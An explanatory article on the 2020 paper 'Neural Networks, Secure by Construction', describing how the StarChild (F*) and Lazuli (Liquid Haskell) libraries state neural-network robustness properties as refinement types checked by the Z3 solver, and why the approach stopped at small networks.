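# "Neural Networks, Secure by Construction" (2020): Checking Neural Networks with Refinement Types

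## Verifying neural networks before the paper: robustness, solvers and types

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained network has some property for every input in a chosen set, including untested ones. *Neural networks, secure by construction* (Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2020) proposed doing this inside a programming language. The programmer writes the property as part of the network's type, and the type checker, which ordinarily catches errors such as adding a number to text, must prove that the network has it. The researchers wrote two libraries for this, StarChild and Lazuli, which could handle only small networks. The proposal grew out of a 2019 experiment in which some of the same researchers tried to verify a single artificial neuron in three ways.

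### Networks and adversarial examples

A feed-forward network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier the input might be the brightness of each pixel, and the output a score for each possible label. The network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron does one small calculation. It multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant, the bias b:

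z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Then it applies an activation function to z. One common choice is ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Another is the sigmoid, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without activation functions, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could separate classes only with a straight boundary.

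The programmer chooses the number of layers and neurons, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes rules for telling a 0 from a 3, so when the network confuses them, there is no faulty line of code to find.

An attacker can easily provoke such confusions with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that the network gets it wrong. Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)*, show a handwritten 0 that a network classifies correctly. After a seemingly insignificant change to the pixels, the same network classifies it as a 3 with 92% confidence. Given an input x, the attacker looks for the smallest vector r such that the network classifies x + r differently from x.

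Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the example of a self-driving car whose vision unit fails to recognise pedestrians. They trace the concern to a paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found the weakness in even the most accurate networks. The usual remedy, adversarial training, trains the network on examples altered in the worst ways. Cordeiro and colleagues call it a partial solution to a problem that was still open in 2025.

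Robustness is the absence of adversarial examples near a given input. Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020), in *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, define it with a ball of radius ε around a sample input x₀:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the network gives x the class of x₀.

The double bars measure distance, and ε sets how much tampering the network has to withstand. For a network that returns a number instead of a class, the conclusion is that the two outputs differ by at most some small δ. In both cases the statement covers every point of the ball, and almost none of those points occur in the training data, so passing any number of tests does not prove it. The statement is also local, so a proof for one image of a 0 does not cover the points around the next image. A person still has to choose ε and the measure of distance.

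### Solvers and refinement types

One tool for statements of this kind is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that automatically decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. The solver used here is Z3. According to *Arithmetic*, a page of Microsoft's Z3 guide, the user declares unknowns and asserts formulas about them, and Z3 looks for values that make all the formulas true.

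To check a property for all inputs, the solver searches for a counterexample. For robustness, this is an x inside the ball that the network assigns to a different class than x₀. If Z3 finds such an x, it is an adversarial example. If Z3 proves that none exists, the network is robust around x₀.

How well Z3 works depends on the arithmetic in the formulas. When they only add unknowns and multiply them by fixed numbers, Z3 uses the dual simplex method, a standard procedure for deciding whether linear inequalities have a common solution. When unknowns multiply one another, the search takes a lot of computation, and Z3 may return "unknown" or run forever. A trained network's weights are fixed numbers, so its weighted sums are linear. ReLU is still manageable because it is a choice between two linear cases, but the sigmoid is harder because it contains an exponential.

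An ordinary type specifies what kind of value something is, such as a real number. A refinement type narrows that with a logical condition, so x : R{x > 0} is the type of real numbers greater than zero. F* and Liquid Haskell are functional languages with refinement types, and both use an SMT solver to check the conditions.

The factorial function, an example in F*'s *Write ML-like code*, shows how a type becomes a query. The type nat is x:int{x ≥ 0}, the integers from zero up. The programmer declares that factorial takes a nat and returns a nat, and defines factorial n as 1 if n = 0, and otherwise as n × factorial (n − 1). For the second branch to respect the declaration, two things have to be true:

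- if n ≥ 0 and n ≠ 0, then n − 1 ≥ 0, so that the inner call receives a legitimate argument;
- if in addition factorial (n − 1) ≥ 0, then n × factorial (n − 1) ≥ 0, so that the result is legitimate too.

The type checker derives these obligations from the code and passes them to Z3. If Z3 confirms them, the type checker accepts the program without the programmer writing a proof. But as F*'s *Interfacing with an SMT solver* acknowledges, this process produces no proof that can be checked separately, so the user has to trust both Z3 and the translation into its language.

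Robustness fits the notation closely, as Komendantskaya and colleagues pointed out in 2020. A network f is robust around x₀, with y₀ as the right output there, if it has the type

f : (x : Rⁿ{‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}) → (y : R{y = y₀}).

### Three routes for one neuron

Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh launched its Lab for AI and Verification in March 2019, at first to support master's and doctoral students in AI and robotics. In a talk that May, *Verification of Neural Networks for the masses*, Komendantskaya (2019) described a split in the field. People who studied attacks on particular networks worked in Python with Z3, while those who proved general theorems about learning used interactive theorem provers such as Coq (now Rocq), where a person writes a proof and the computer checks it. Komendantskaya tried both routes, and F* as a possible bridge between them, on the same small problem. The July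 2019 paper compares them in more detail and discusses which would suit students for whom verification is a secondary subject.

The problem was to verify a perceptron, a single neuron that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias is at least 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. It was trained in Python to compute logical AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Training produced a bias of about −0.184 and weights of about 0.194 and 0.195. The proof had to show that the output is 1 whenever both inputs are at least 0.7, so that tampering could lower each input from 1 by up to 0.3 without changing the output.

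**Python and Z3.** Using Z3 from Python is the easiest route for students, who already know Python, but Z3 has no access to the network. The demonstration script *Perceptron4.py* contains a line asking Z3 to show that the perceptron's prediction equals 1 for all inputs. The line is commented out because it produces an error. The Python code has to compare an actual number with zero, but Z3 supplies only a symbol.

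So the solver does a simpler job. The student defines a region, here inputs from 0.7 to 1.5, and a "ladder" of evenly spaced values. Z3 lists the ladder values that lie in the region, and Python runs the perceptron on each. This is a test, and it becomes a proof only if someone shows by hand that a network with no errors at those values has none between them either.

The published listing illustrates the danger. Its test values stop at 0.95, so it checks 36 points in one corner of the region and leaves the rest, up to 1.5, untested. This does no harm for this perceptron because both weights are positive, so the sum is smallest at (0.7, 0.7), which is one of the points tested. That shortcut does not work in general for networks with hidden layers. Moving numbers between the two systems is also fragile. When Komendantskaya and colleagues asked Z3 for ten decimal places instead of twenty, it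 returned "0.9500000000?", with a question mark to show that digits were missing, and Python could not read that as a number.

They conclude that the method cannot in principle prove anything directly about the implemented network. That is a little strong, since a student could retype the perceptron as a Z3 formula and get a real proof. But that proof would be about the retyped copy, and nothing would guarantee that the copy matches the original.

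In Coq, the neuron is a mathematical object whose definition includes conditions, such as that the weights lie between −1 and 1. Coq can prove theorems about every neuron that meets these conditions. Komendantskaya and colleagues give a short proof that the next output of any such neuron, on any list of inputs, is 0 or 1, which testing in Python could not establish.

The particular perceptron caused more trouble. Real numbers are hard to work with in Coq. According to Rocq's *Library Coq.Reals.RIneq*, the library derives its several hundred basic facts about them from 17 primitive ones, so even simple arithmetic can require a proof. The 2019 version used fractions instead, rounding the weights and the threshold to 2/10, and allowed only whole numbers as inputs, so an input of 0.7 could not be expressed. When the researchers used Coq to compute the output for the input (1, 1), it printed a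 few hundred lines of half-evaluated code. Because Coq did not finish the evaluation, they also could not prove by simplification that the output is 1.

That last failure probably comes more from the example than from Coq. The listing ends the perceptron's definition with the keyword Qed, which makes Coq hide the contents from later calculations, and the printed output stops at the unexpanded name "Perceptron". Ending it with Defined should have let the calculation finish. The complaints about real numbers and about the time a Python programmer needs to learn Coq are stronger.

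Theorem provers have since become better suited to verifying neural networks. In *Formalizing Neural Networks*, Brucker and Stell (2026) define feed-forward networks in the prover Isabelle/HOL and verify safety properties of them. *TorchLean: Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* describes a framework for running and verifying networks in the prover Lean.

**F*.** The F* definition of the neuron is much like the Coq one, but it uses real numbers, which F* passes to Z3's linear arithmetic solver. The perceptron now has weights 0.194 and 0.195 and a threshold of 0.184, which is the negative bias moved to the other side of the inequality. Komendantskaya and colleagues state the robustness claim in one line: for all m and n, if m ≥ 0.7 and n ≥ 0.7, the next output of the perceptron on [m; n] is 1. F* proves this automatically, without a pen-and-paper argument.

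The result is easy to check by hand. Both weights are positive, so the worst case is again the corner where both inputs are 0.7:

0.194 × 0.7 + 0.195 × 0.7 = 0.272

This is above 0.184, so the output is 1 there and for all larger inputs. The F* statement has no upper limit, so it is stronger than a claim about inputs within 0.3 of 1. The result also holds with 0.5 in place of 0.7, as in the May talk, because the sum at that corner is 0.1945, just above the threshold.

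But the theorem covers only one row of the truth table. On the input (1, 0) the weighted sum is 0.194, which also exceeds 0.184, so the perceptron outputs 1. The same happens on (0, 1). With 0 standing for false, as in the published table, this neuron computes OR rather than AND. The encoding probably changed. *Perceptron4.py* uses 1 and −1 as its outputs, and if −1 stands for false in the inputs as well, the trained weights do compute AND. F* correctly proved the statement it was given, which is true of both AND and OR. The documentation of *StarChild* has a separate claim for each of the four rows, with a slack of 0.24.

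The proof is also about a copy of the neuron, since someone rounded the Python weights to three decimals and typed them into F*. The objection to a retyped Z3 formula therefore applies here as well, although the margins are wide enough to make the rounding harmless. F* did remove the gap within the verification itself, because the definition of the neuron and the claim about it were now written in the same language, and F* passed both to Z3.

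In the talk, Komendantskaya said that computing with the neuron in F* remained hard. She also described a claim that Z3 could settle as an assertion, but that F* rejected with a type error when it was restated as a lemma, the form in which other proofs could use it. The July paper is more optimistic and describes "a promise in such languages for teaching neural network verification".

The single-neuron example showed that a robustness claim can be short and readable, and that a type checker can prove it automatically. It did not show how much computation larger networks would need, because the entire query reduced to one linear inequality in two unknowns. Each ReLU neuron in a hidden layer gives the solver two cases to consider, so ten of them allow up to 1,024 combinations. A sigmoid takes the query outside linear arithmetic.

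## The 2020 paper: stating a network's properties as types

StarChild, an F* library, and Lazuli, its Liquid Haskell counterpart, extend the single-neuron experiment in F* to feed-forward networks with several layers. Wen Kokke created the Lazuli repository in December 2019 and the StarChild repository a month later. Kokke and colleagues presented the paper on 30 November 2020 at the 18th Asian Symposium on Programming Languages and Systems, held online. Springer published it in volume 12470 of *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, pages 67 to 85. Kokke and David Aspinall worked at the University of Edinburgh, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Daniel Kienitz at Heriot-Watt, and Robert Atkey at the University of Strathclyde.

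Kokke and colleagues claim that a user can write a property in the same language as the network and leave the proof to F*, without changing the network's representation or learning about SMT solvers. They concluded from their first experiments that this could greatly reduce the burden of verifying neural networks.

### From Keras to a typed network

The user trains the network in Keras, a Python library for neural networks. *StarChild*'s script convert.py then reads the saved model and writes an F* file containing its weights. The script handles only some Keras models, and *StarChild* supports three activation functions: ReLU, sigmoid and softmax, which turns the outputs of the last layer into probabilities that add up to 1. In slides for an invited talk in September 2020, Komendantskaya and colleagues point out that every exported network has the same syntax. The user works with the data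 and the F* file, while Python and Z3 run in the background.

A layer in the F* file is a record with three fields. The talk's example is a single neuron for logical AND, with these contents:

- weights: [[0.5]; [0.5]]
- biases: [−0.9]
- activation: Threshold, the 0-or-1 rule of the 2019 perceptron

A layer with two inputs and one output has the type "layer 2 1". Its weights form a table with one row per input and one column per output, and it has one bias per output. If the table had three rows, the definition would not fit the type and F* would reject it.

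The constructor NLast turns the layer into a complete network of type "network 2 1 1", where the last number counts the layers. In a longer network, each layer must output as many numbers as the next one takes in, and the types include the sizes needed to check this. A Python programmer would usually discover a mismatch only when running the program.

Lazuli works in much the same way. Its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Lazuli* (2019), gives the AND gate the type "NetworkN 2 1", without a layer count. Haskell has no refinement types of its own, so the programmer puts this type in a special comment that Liquid Haskell reads. The ordinary Haskell compiler skips the comment and treats the gate only as a Network.

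The claim that the representation need not change is therefore true once the network is in F*. Converting it to F* does change the representation, but a script does the conversion, which is an improvement on 2019, when someone rounded the weights and typed them in by hand. The proof still depends on the script being correct, because F* checks only the exported file and cannot compare it with the Keras model.

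### How a property becomes a type

To prove anything about the network, F* has to translate it into formulas for Z3. The translation is direct because the functions are pure, meaning that the result depends only on the arguments and the call changes nothing else. The definition of a pure function can be used as an equation. For the gate above, it is

run model [x₁; x₂] = S(−0.9 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂),

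where S is the threshold function. Z3 can replace the left side with the right side wherever it occurs. A Python function gives no such equation in general, since it may read a file or change a variable between one call and the next. In the paper that accompanied the talk, Komendantskaya and colleagues give this as the reason why F* and Liquid Haskell can hold both the network and its properties.

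Suppose the user wants the gate to output 1 whenever both inputs are within 0.1 of 1. The talk calls such inputs "truthy". The user writes a small function, verify, which does nothing except run the network:

verify x₁ x₂ = run model [x₁; x₂]

The property goes into its type:

(x₁ : R{truthy x₁}) → (x₂ : R{truthy x₂}) → (y : vector R 1 {y = [1]})

The refinements on x₁ and x₂ limit the inputs to the region of interest, and the refinement on y fixes the output. To accept the definition, F* has to establish that

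if 0.9 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.1 and 0.9 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.1, then S(−0.9 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) = 1.

Z3 searches for a counterexample, a pair of inputs in this range with a weighted sum below 0. The sum is smallest when both inputs are 0.9, where it is −0.9 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 0. The threshold function turns 0 into 1, so no counterexample exists and the function passes the type checker. If the first weight had been 0.499 instead of 0.5, the sum for those inputs would have been −0.0009 and the check would have failed.

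The network keeps its plain type, so the user can write a separate function like `verify` for each property to check. For an image classifier, the property is the robustness type from the previous section, with a vector of pixels as the input. The talk's example is a handwritten-digit network that takes 784 pixel values and returns 10 scores. For every image within 0.01 of the sample, the scores must stay within 0.1 of the known output. The statement is no longer than the one for two inputs, although the proof is much harder.

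A type of this kind also describes the set of all networks with the property. Komendantskaya and colleagues consider this one of the main attractions. The network can be trained and later changed in Python or elsewhere, and each new version has to pass the same type check. If a network fails, the engineer can retrain it without changing the specification.

### Assertions in F* and tests in Liquid Haskell

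The documentation of *StarChild* uses assertions instead of function types. An assertion is a statement that F* must prove before it accepts the file. For the AND gate, one assertion is that, for all x₁ and x₂, if both are truthy, the model outputs [1]. The programmer writes out the "for all" and the "if", and needs no extra function.

The assertion has the same mathematical content as verify. The function type is more useful in a larger program, because any code that calls verify with truthy arguments can rely on the result being 1. The assertion is a one-off check, though it is easier to read for someone who knows logic but not refinement types.

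In Lazuli a property looks like a software test. The library defines TRUE as the type of Boolean values that equal True, so it has only one member. The programmer writes a function that runs the network on x₁ and x₂ and compares the result with the expected output, then gives it the type

Truthy → Truthy → TRUE.

Liquid Haskell now has to prove that the comparison is true for every pair of truthy numbers. The type doesn't need an explicit "for all", since a function type already covers every permitted argument. Without the refinements, this would be an ordinary Haskell function that a programmer could test on a few values.

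The programmer has slightly more to do than in F*, because each layer and network needs the annotation "reflect" to make its definition available to the solver. F* translates pure definitions automatically. In the documentation as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the definition of Truthy names the value v but mistakenly puts the bounds on x, so a user would have to change x to v before trying the example.

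Both libraries check the gate on the four exact rows of the truth table, then on all inputs within a tolerance of each row (0.24 in StarChild and 0.1 in Lazuli). The 2019 theorem was true of OR as well as AND, and checking all four rows fixes this problem.

### The AND gate in numbers

StarChild's gate uses a sigmoid where the talk's gate uses a threshold. Both weights are 228300/13, or about 17,562, and the bias is −337910/13, or about −25,993. The weighted sum is therefore

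z = (228300(x₁ + x₂) − 337910) / 13.

Only the sum of the inputs matters, and z grows with it. For each kind of input it is enough to look at the least favourable corner, with ε = 0.24:

| Inputs | Least favourable x₁ + x₂ | z at that point | True sigmoid of z | Asserted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both near 1 | 0.76 + 0.76 = 1.52 | about 700 | 1 minus about 10⁻³⁰⁴ | 1 |
| One near 0, one near 1 | 0.24 + 1.24 = 1.48 | −2 | about 0.12 | 0 |
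| Both near 0 | 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 | about −17,564 | about 10⁻⁷⁶²⁸ | 0 |

The assertions require outputs of exactly 0 and exactly 1, but a sigmoid never produces either. *The Sigmoid Function and the Universal Approximation Theorem*, a machine-checked proof in Isabelle, shows that the function is always positive. So the assertion that the gate returns 0 when one input is near 0 and the other near 1 is false for a true sigmoid.

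Even with rounding, the output is not always 0. On the exact input (0, 1), z is about −8,432, and the sigmoid is so close to 0 that a computer using ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers would print 0. But on (0.24, 1.24), it would print about 0.12.

The documentation nevertheless presents the gate as verified, which makes sense only if F* was reasoning about a different activation function. Komendantskaya and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with piecewise-linear approximation, which replaces the curve with straight segments so that Z3 does not have to handle the exponential. The only solver they knew of that supported exponentials directly was MetiTarski. According to its documentation, there was very little hope of a proof beyond four or five variables.

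StarChild's documentation gives no formula for the approximation, but the numbers suggest one:

- h(z) = 0 if z ≤ −2
- h(z) = 1/2 + z/4 if −2 < z < 2
- h(z) = 1 if z ≥ 2

The middle segment is the tangent to the sigmoid at z = 0, with a slope of 1/4. It reaches 0 at −2, which is the value of z at the least favourable corner. With this function, the gate returns 0 for mixed inputs only if 1 + 2ε ≤ 1.48, so 0.24 is the largest tolerance that F* could prove. The library probably uses this function, although any function that is 0 up to −2 and 1 from 700 onwards would also satisfy the assertions.

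A tolerance of 0.24 is close to the largest that a single neuron can achieve. At 0.25, the point (0.75, 0.75), which should give 1, lies exactly halfway between (0.25, 1.25) and (1.25, 0.25), which should both give 0. A neuron separates its inputs with a straight line, and no straight line can put two points on one side and their midpoint on the other. Yet the four regions together cover only 23% of the square of inputs between 0 and 1. The user has not specified an answer for the rest of the square, which includes inputs such as (0.5, 0.5).

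### What the approximation does to the guarantee

If the library uses h, F* has proved that an altered network, a gate with h as its activation function, returns exactly 0 or 1 in the four regions. The talk's slides include a general acknowledgment that one "can verify a different object!"

For this gate, a short additional argument extends the theorem to the original sigmoid. The sigmoid always increases with z, so its output is at most about 0.12 wherever the theorem gives 0, and practically 1 wherever the theorem gives 1. Rounding the output to the nearest whole number therefore gives the right answer in all these cases. The approximation makes almost no difference here because the weights are so large that the sigmoid behaves almost like a threshold, with z rising from −2 to 2 while the sum of the inputs rises by only about 0.0002.

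The argument is harder to make for a network with more layers. The sigmoid and h differ by up to 0.12, with the largest difference at −2 and 2. The next layer multiplies any such error in a hidden neuron by a weight. With a weight as large as the gate's, an error of 0.12 would shift the next weighted sum by about 2,100, which could easily reverse the answer. A proof for the approximated network therefore applies to the trained one only if someone also bounds the accumulated error.

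One solution is to use the approximated network in practice as well. Komendantskaya and Aspinall argue in a project report that a neural network, unlike most handwritten programs, is one of many acceptable solutions to the same task. Engineers usually do not mind which one they get if its predictions are accurate enough, so they are free to "verify and deploy a different" network. They can put the straight segments in before training, so that the weights adapt to them, or afterwards, though they should then measure the accuracy again. Either way, the theorem applies to the network in use. The argument is convincing for a network that its owner can modify, but it does not help an auditor assessing a system already in service.

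The alternative is to keep the sigmoid and enclose it between two linear functions. The solver then allows any output between them. If it finds no counterexample in that band, the true sigmoid has none either. For the AND gate, a band extending 0.12 above and below h would contain the curve. The solver could not prove that the output is 0 for mixed inputs, but it could prove that the output is at most 0.12, which is true of the original gate.

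However, a wide band allows outputs that the real network never produces, so the solver may report counterexamples that do not exist. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024) note that common linear bounds on the sigmoid can be too loose and slow verification down. They developed bounds with an adjustable slope to make the approximation tighter.

ReLU is already piecewise linear, so it needs none of this. The claim that users need not learn about SMT solvers is therefore only partly true. They can write a property and have it checked without knowing about solvers, but they have to know what Z3 can and cannot calculate to choose an activation function or to understand what a successful check of a sigmoid network means.

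A smaller discrepancy remains even with ReLU, because the solver works with exact real numbers while a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. *To Zip Through the Cost Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2025) explains that Liquid Haskell's solver treats Haskell's floating-point type Double as real numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues still listed this mismatch among the field's unsolved problems in 2025. It is harmless in Lazuli's version of the AND gate, where z stays at least about 4,900 away from 0 in the regions tested. In the talk's version, the weighted sum at the least favourable corner is exactly 0, and a rounding error in the wrong direction would change the output from 1 to 0.

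## Why the method stopped at small networks

Kokke and colleagues end the abstract of their 2020 paper by reporting that "SMT solvers do not scale to the sizes required for neural network verification". The *StarChild* library came with two example models for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, and according to its documentation, F* "chokes up" when it type-checks the larger one. The documentation still included this statement when the owner archived the repository in September 2023.

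The documentation names one model file, Fashion_MNIST_PCA_100_ReLU_64_Softmax_10. If the name describes the network, it has 100 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which makes 100 × 64 + 64 + 64 × 10 + 10 = 7,114 weights and biases. It is unclear whether this is the larger of the two models. If it is, F* failed on a network that was tiny even by 2020 standards.

### The size of the query

In the paper for their 2020 talk, Komendantskaya and colleagues explain the problem with a classifier for handwritten digits. The images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and 10 outputs, the number of weights and biases is

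784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770.

In their slides, they call this the smallest reasonable network for the task, yet they expect the resulting query to be too much for any SMT solver. The network's 101,770 weights and biases are constants in the query, and the 784 pixels are unknowns. Each pixel feeds 128 hidden neurons, and each of those feeds 10 outputs. If the type checker replaces every hidden neuron with its formula, each pixel occurs at least 128 × 10 = 1,280 times, for a total of about a million occurrences.

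A solver can avoid much of this repetition by giving each hidden neuron's output a name and defining it once. It cannot avoid the choices that ReLU introduces. For a neuron with weighted sum z and output h, the query contains the condition

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

The simplex method works on a list of inequalities that must all hold, so it cannot handle the "or". The solver has to pick one side, add it to the list and move to the next neuron. With 128 neurons, there are 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

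Z3 can rule out many combinations at once. Suppose two neurons have the weighted sums x − 1 and −x. They cannot both be positive, because x would have to be above 1 and below 0. Once Z3 finds this contradiction, it can discard every combination in which both are positive, a quarter of the total. But it has to find such contradictions during the search, and nothing guarantees that there are enough of them.

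The difficulty also depends on ε. If each pixel may change by at most ε, a neuron's weighted sum changes by at most ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values. For example, a neuron might have 784 weights with an average absolute value of 0.05, and a weighted sum of 2 for the original image. For ε = 0.01, the sum can change by at most about 0.4, so it stays positive and the solver has only one case to consider. For ε = 0.1, it can change by up to about 3.9, so the solver has to consider both positive and negative sums. The same network can therefore be easy to verify for a small ε but infeasible to verify for a larger one.

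Sigmoid and softmax cause a separate problem. For polynomials, Z3 can divide the space of unknowns into finitely many regions where no polynomial changes sign, and test one point in each. Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues (2022) point out in *CheckINN* that this technique does not cover the non-linear activation functions in neural networks, since an exponential is not a polynomial.

The digit classifier's only exponentials are in the softmax at the end. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the solver can ignore it when checking only that the same digit keeps the highest score. To check the talk's version of the property, in which every score must stay within 0.1 of a known value, the solver needs the exponentials or a bound on them.

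### The cost of lists

Some of the trouble came from the library rather than from Z3. StarChild stores a layer's weights as a list of lists, so the prover has to unfold the definition of a list step by step to reach an entry. In *Neural Networks in Imandra*, Desmartin, Passmore and Komendantskaya (2022) found that this representation made proofs very inefficient in Imandra, a functional language with a built-in theorem prover, and noted that the 2020 paper had already reported the same effect.

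Their test case was ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. With matrices represented as lists, Imandra could not verify even pruned versions, from which the researchers had removed the least important weights. They then redefined a matrix as a function from row and column numbers to entries, so that Imandra could look up entries directly. For the first property in the benchmark, Imandra then reached an answer on 20 pruned networks and ran out of time on 24. It still failed on the original networks, which the specialised verifier Marabou can handle. A better data structure would probably have let StarChild check larger networks, but not one as large as the digit classifier.

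Lists are better suited to proving theorems about whole families of networks, because a proof can proceed by induction, one layer at a time. Desmartin and colleagues used this approach to prove that a fully connected network of any size with positive weights is monotone, meaning that for positive inputs, raising the inputs never lowers the outputs. However, useful properties that hold for a whole family are hard to find. Robustness around a particular image isn't one, because it depends on the network's actual weights.

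Refinement types themselves scale well when the condition being checked does not involve the weights. *Refty* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses them to check whether a deep learning model is validly constructed. One example is convolution, in which a small square filter slides across an image. In the simplest case, an image of height h and a filter of height k give an output of height h − k + 1. If the image has height 28, a filter of height 3 gives an output of height 26, while a filter of height 30 gives −1, which is an error.

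The solver only has to check that k ≤ h, and this inequality is the same whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. StarChild's own size checks, such as the type "layer 2 1", are similarly easy. They catch mistakes in the network's design, but a network that passes them can still confuse a 0 with a 3.

### What specialised verifiers can handle

Marabou descends from Reluplex, a 2017 algorithm that extends the simplex method to handle ReLU. Reluplex lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU relation, then tries to repair the mismatch. It splits into two cases only when repairs keep failing, so many neurons never need a split. This is much faster than Z3 on networks, but the worst case is still exponential.

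The largest networks call for a cheaper kind of check. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes one based on the margin, the difference between the winning score and a competitor's score. From the weight matrices, a program computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves. The network is robust around x₀ if, for every competitor,

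margin at x₀ > L × ε.

With a margin of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the predicted class stays the same. The calculation needs no case splits and takes milliseconds per input. Murray certifies a test set of 500,000 entries this way, and reports that recent work has applied the method to models with a billion parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the digit classifier has.

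This check scales further, but it is less precise and less general. L is usually larger than the network's true sensitivity near x₀, so the check can reject inputs around which the network is robust. It also proves only robustness, whereas a refinement type can express any condition on inputs and outputs that the programmer can write. The billion-parameter figure therefore applies to robustness checks, not to the verification of arbitrary properties.

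### Exact proofs and rounded networks

The mismatch between exact proofs and rounded arithmetic, which was harmless in Lazuli's AND gate, also affects most specialised tools. The running network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format cannot represent any number between 1,000,000 and 1,000,000.0625, so a network that adds 0.01 to a million and then subtracts a million gets 0 instead of 0.01.

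Murray investigated whether such errors can invalidate a proof, using a formally verified Lipschitz certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. On three image classifiers, Murray found pairs of nearly identical images that the certifier had certified as safe but the network classified differently. The distances between the images were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ in the less precise 16-bit format. At the tolerances normally used for these models, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search starting from ordinary test images found no false certificates.

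That changed when Murray assumed an attacker who controls the weights. The attack adds a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, and L stays the same. In floating point, the large numbers cause rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Similar attacks on the other two models produced 204 and 370 false certificates, and since the search was incomplete, there may be more.

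The gap therefore seems to matter little in practice for an honestly trained network, but it matters a great deal for one from an untrusted supplier, where a buyer might most want a proof. StarChild would have the same weakness, because F* treats the weights and inputs as real numbers.

To account for rounding, Murray calculates an upper bound on its effect and requires the margin to exceed L × ε by at least that much. Most of the models lost few certificates as a result. Murray checked the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. The method also requires activation functions that introduce no rounding of their own, so it works with ReLU but not the sigmoid.

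### Changing the network to suit the proof

Komendantskaya and colleagues responded to the scaling problem by proposing continuous verification as well as calling for better solvers. Continuous verification extends the idea of verifying and deploying a different network to changes other than replacing curved activation functions. The name refers to the continuum of networks that could do the same job. The method is a cycle of training, checking and changing the network that may continue for as long as new data arrive.

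In their slides, Komendantskaya and colleagues match each obstacle with a change to the network. If the network has too many parameters, the engineer makes it smaller and retrains it, or prunes it. If the network lacks the property, the engineer retrains it with the property as part of the training goal.

The Fashion-MNIST model appears to be an example of shrinking. The "PCA" in its name stands for principal component analysis, which here condenses each image's 784 pixels into 100 weighted sums that keep as much of the variation between images as possible. With all 784 pixels as inputs, the same network would have 50,890 weights and biases instead of 7,114. A robustness proof for the smaller network can still apply to the original images, because principal component analysis without rescaling never increases the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two images. All images within ε of the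 sample therefore remain within ε after the conversion. The deployed system then has to include the conversion.

To train for a property, the engineer changes the loss, the measure of error that the training algorithm tries to reduce. Suppose the output for an altered input x should stay within δ of the output for x₀. The engineer can add the penalty

max(0, |f(x) − f(x₀)| − δ),

which is zero when the condition holds and grows as the violation gets worse. Training applies this only to the altered inputs it happens to try, so the verifier still has to check the rest of the ball. The Lipschitz method relies on similar cooperation, as Murray's image models had been trained specifically to be robust. Its success on large networks is good evidence for the idea behind continuous verification, though not for refinement types as the way to carry it out.

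StarChild and Lazuli take a finished network and accept or reject it. This is weaker than the usual meaning of "secure by construction", the phrase in the 2020 paper's title. In software engineering, it usually means that the way a program is built guarantees its security. A program that passes the type checker does contain a verified network, but the libraries don't help users find a network that will pass.

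Komendantskaya and colleagues acknowledged this and called program synthesis, in which a tool generates a program from its type, "the missing part". A slide shows the idea as a function with the placeholder "?NETWORK?" in place of the trained network.

Filling that placeholder with a solver would be much harder than checking a network. A check fixes the weights w and tests whether the property holds for all inputs x. For synthesis, the solver must find a w for which the property holds for all x. The weights are then unknowns too, so the query multiplies unknowns together, which Z3 handles poorly. According to *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?*, research on program synthesis generally deals with tens or hundreds of operations, while modern networks have millions of weights. Networks of useful size therefore have to be trained in the ordinary way, with a suitable loss.

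Komendantskaya and Aspinall summarise a comparison of training methods from the same project, which led to a 2022 paper by Marco Casadio and colleagues, *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. The researchers found that the methods train networks for different definitions of robustness, and that not every definition can go directly into a loss function. They concluded that training for even a property as simple as robustness "is fraught with difficult choices and pitfalls".

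A network can be robust under one definition and not under another. Suppose a small change to the image lowers the correct digit's score from 0.99 to 0.51. That digit still has the highest score, so the network is robust if the class only has to stay the same, but not if scores may move by at most 0.1. Conversely, two top scores of 0.48 and 0.45 can swap, changing the class, while each moves by only 0.03. A Lipschitz bound is more demanding than a limit on the change in score because it sets such a limit for every distance. If an input is within ε of the sample, its output differs from the sample's output by at most L × ε.

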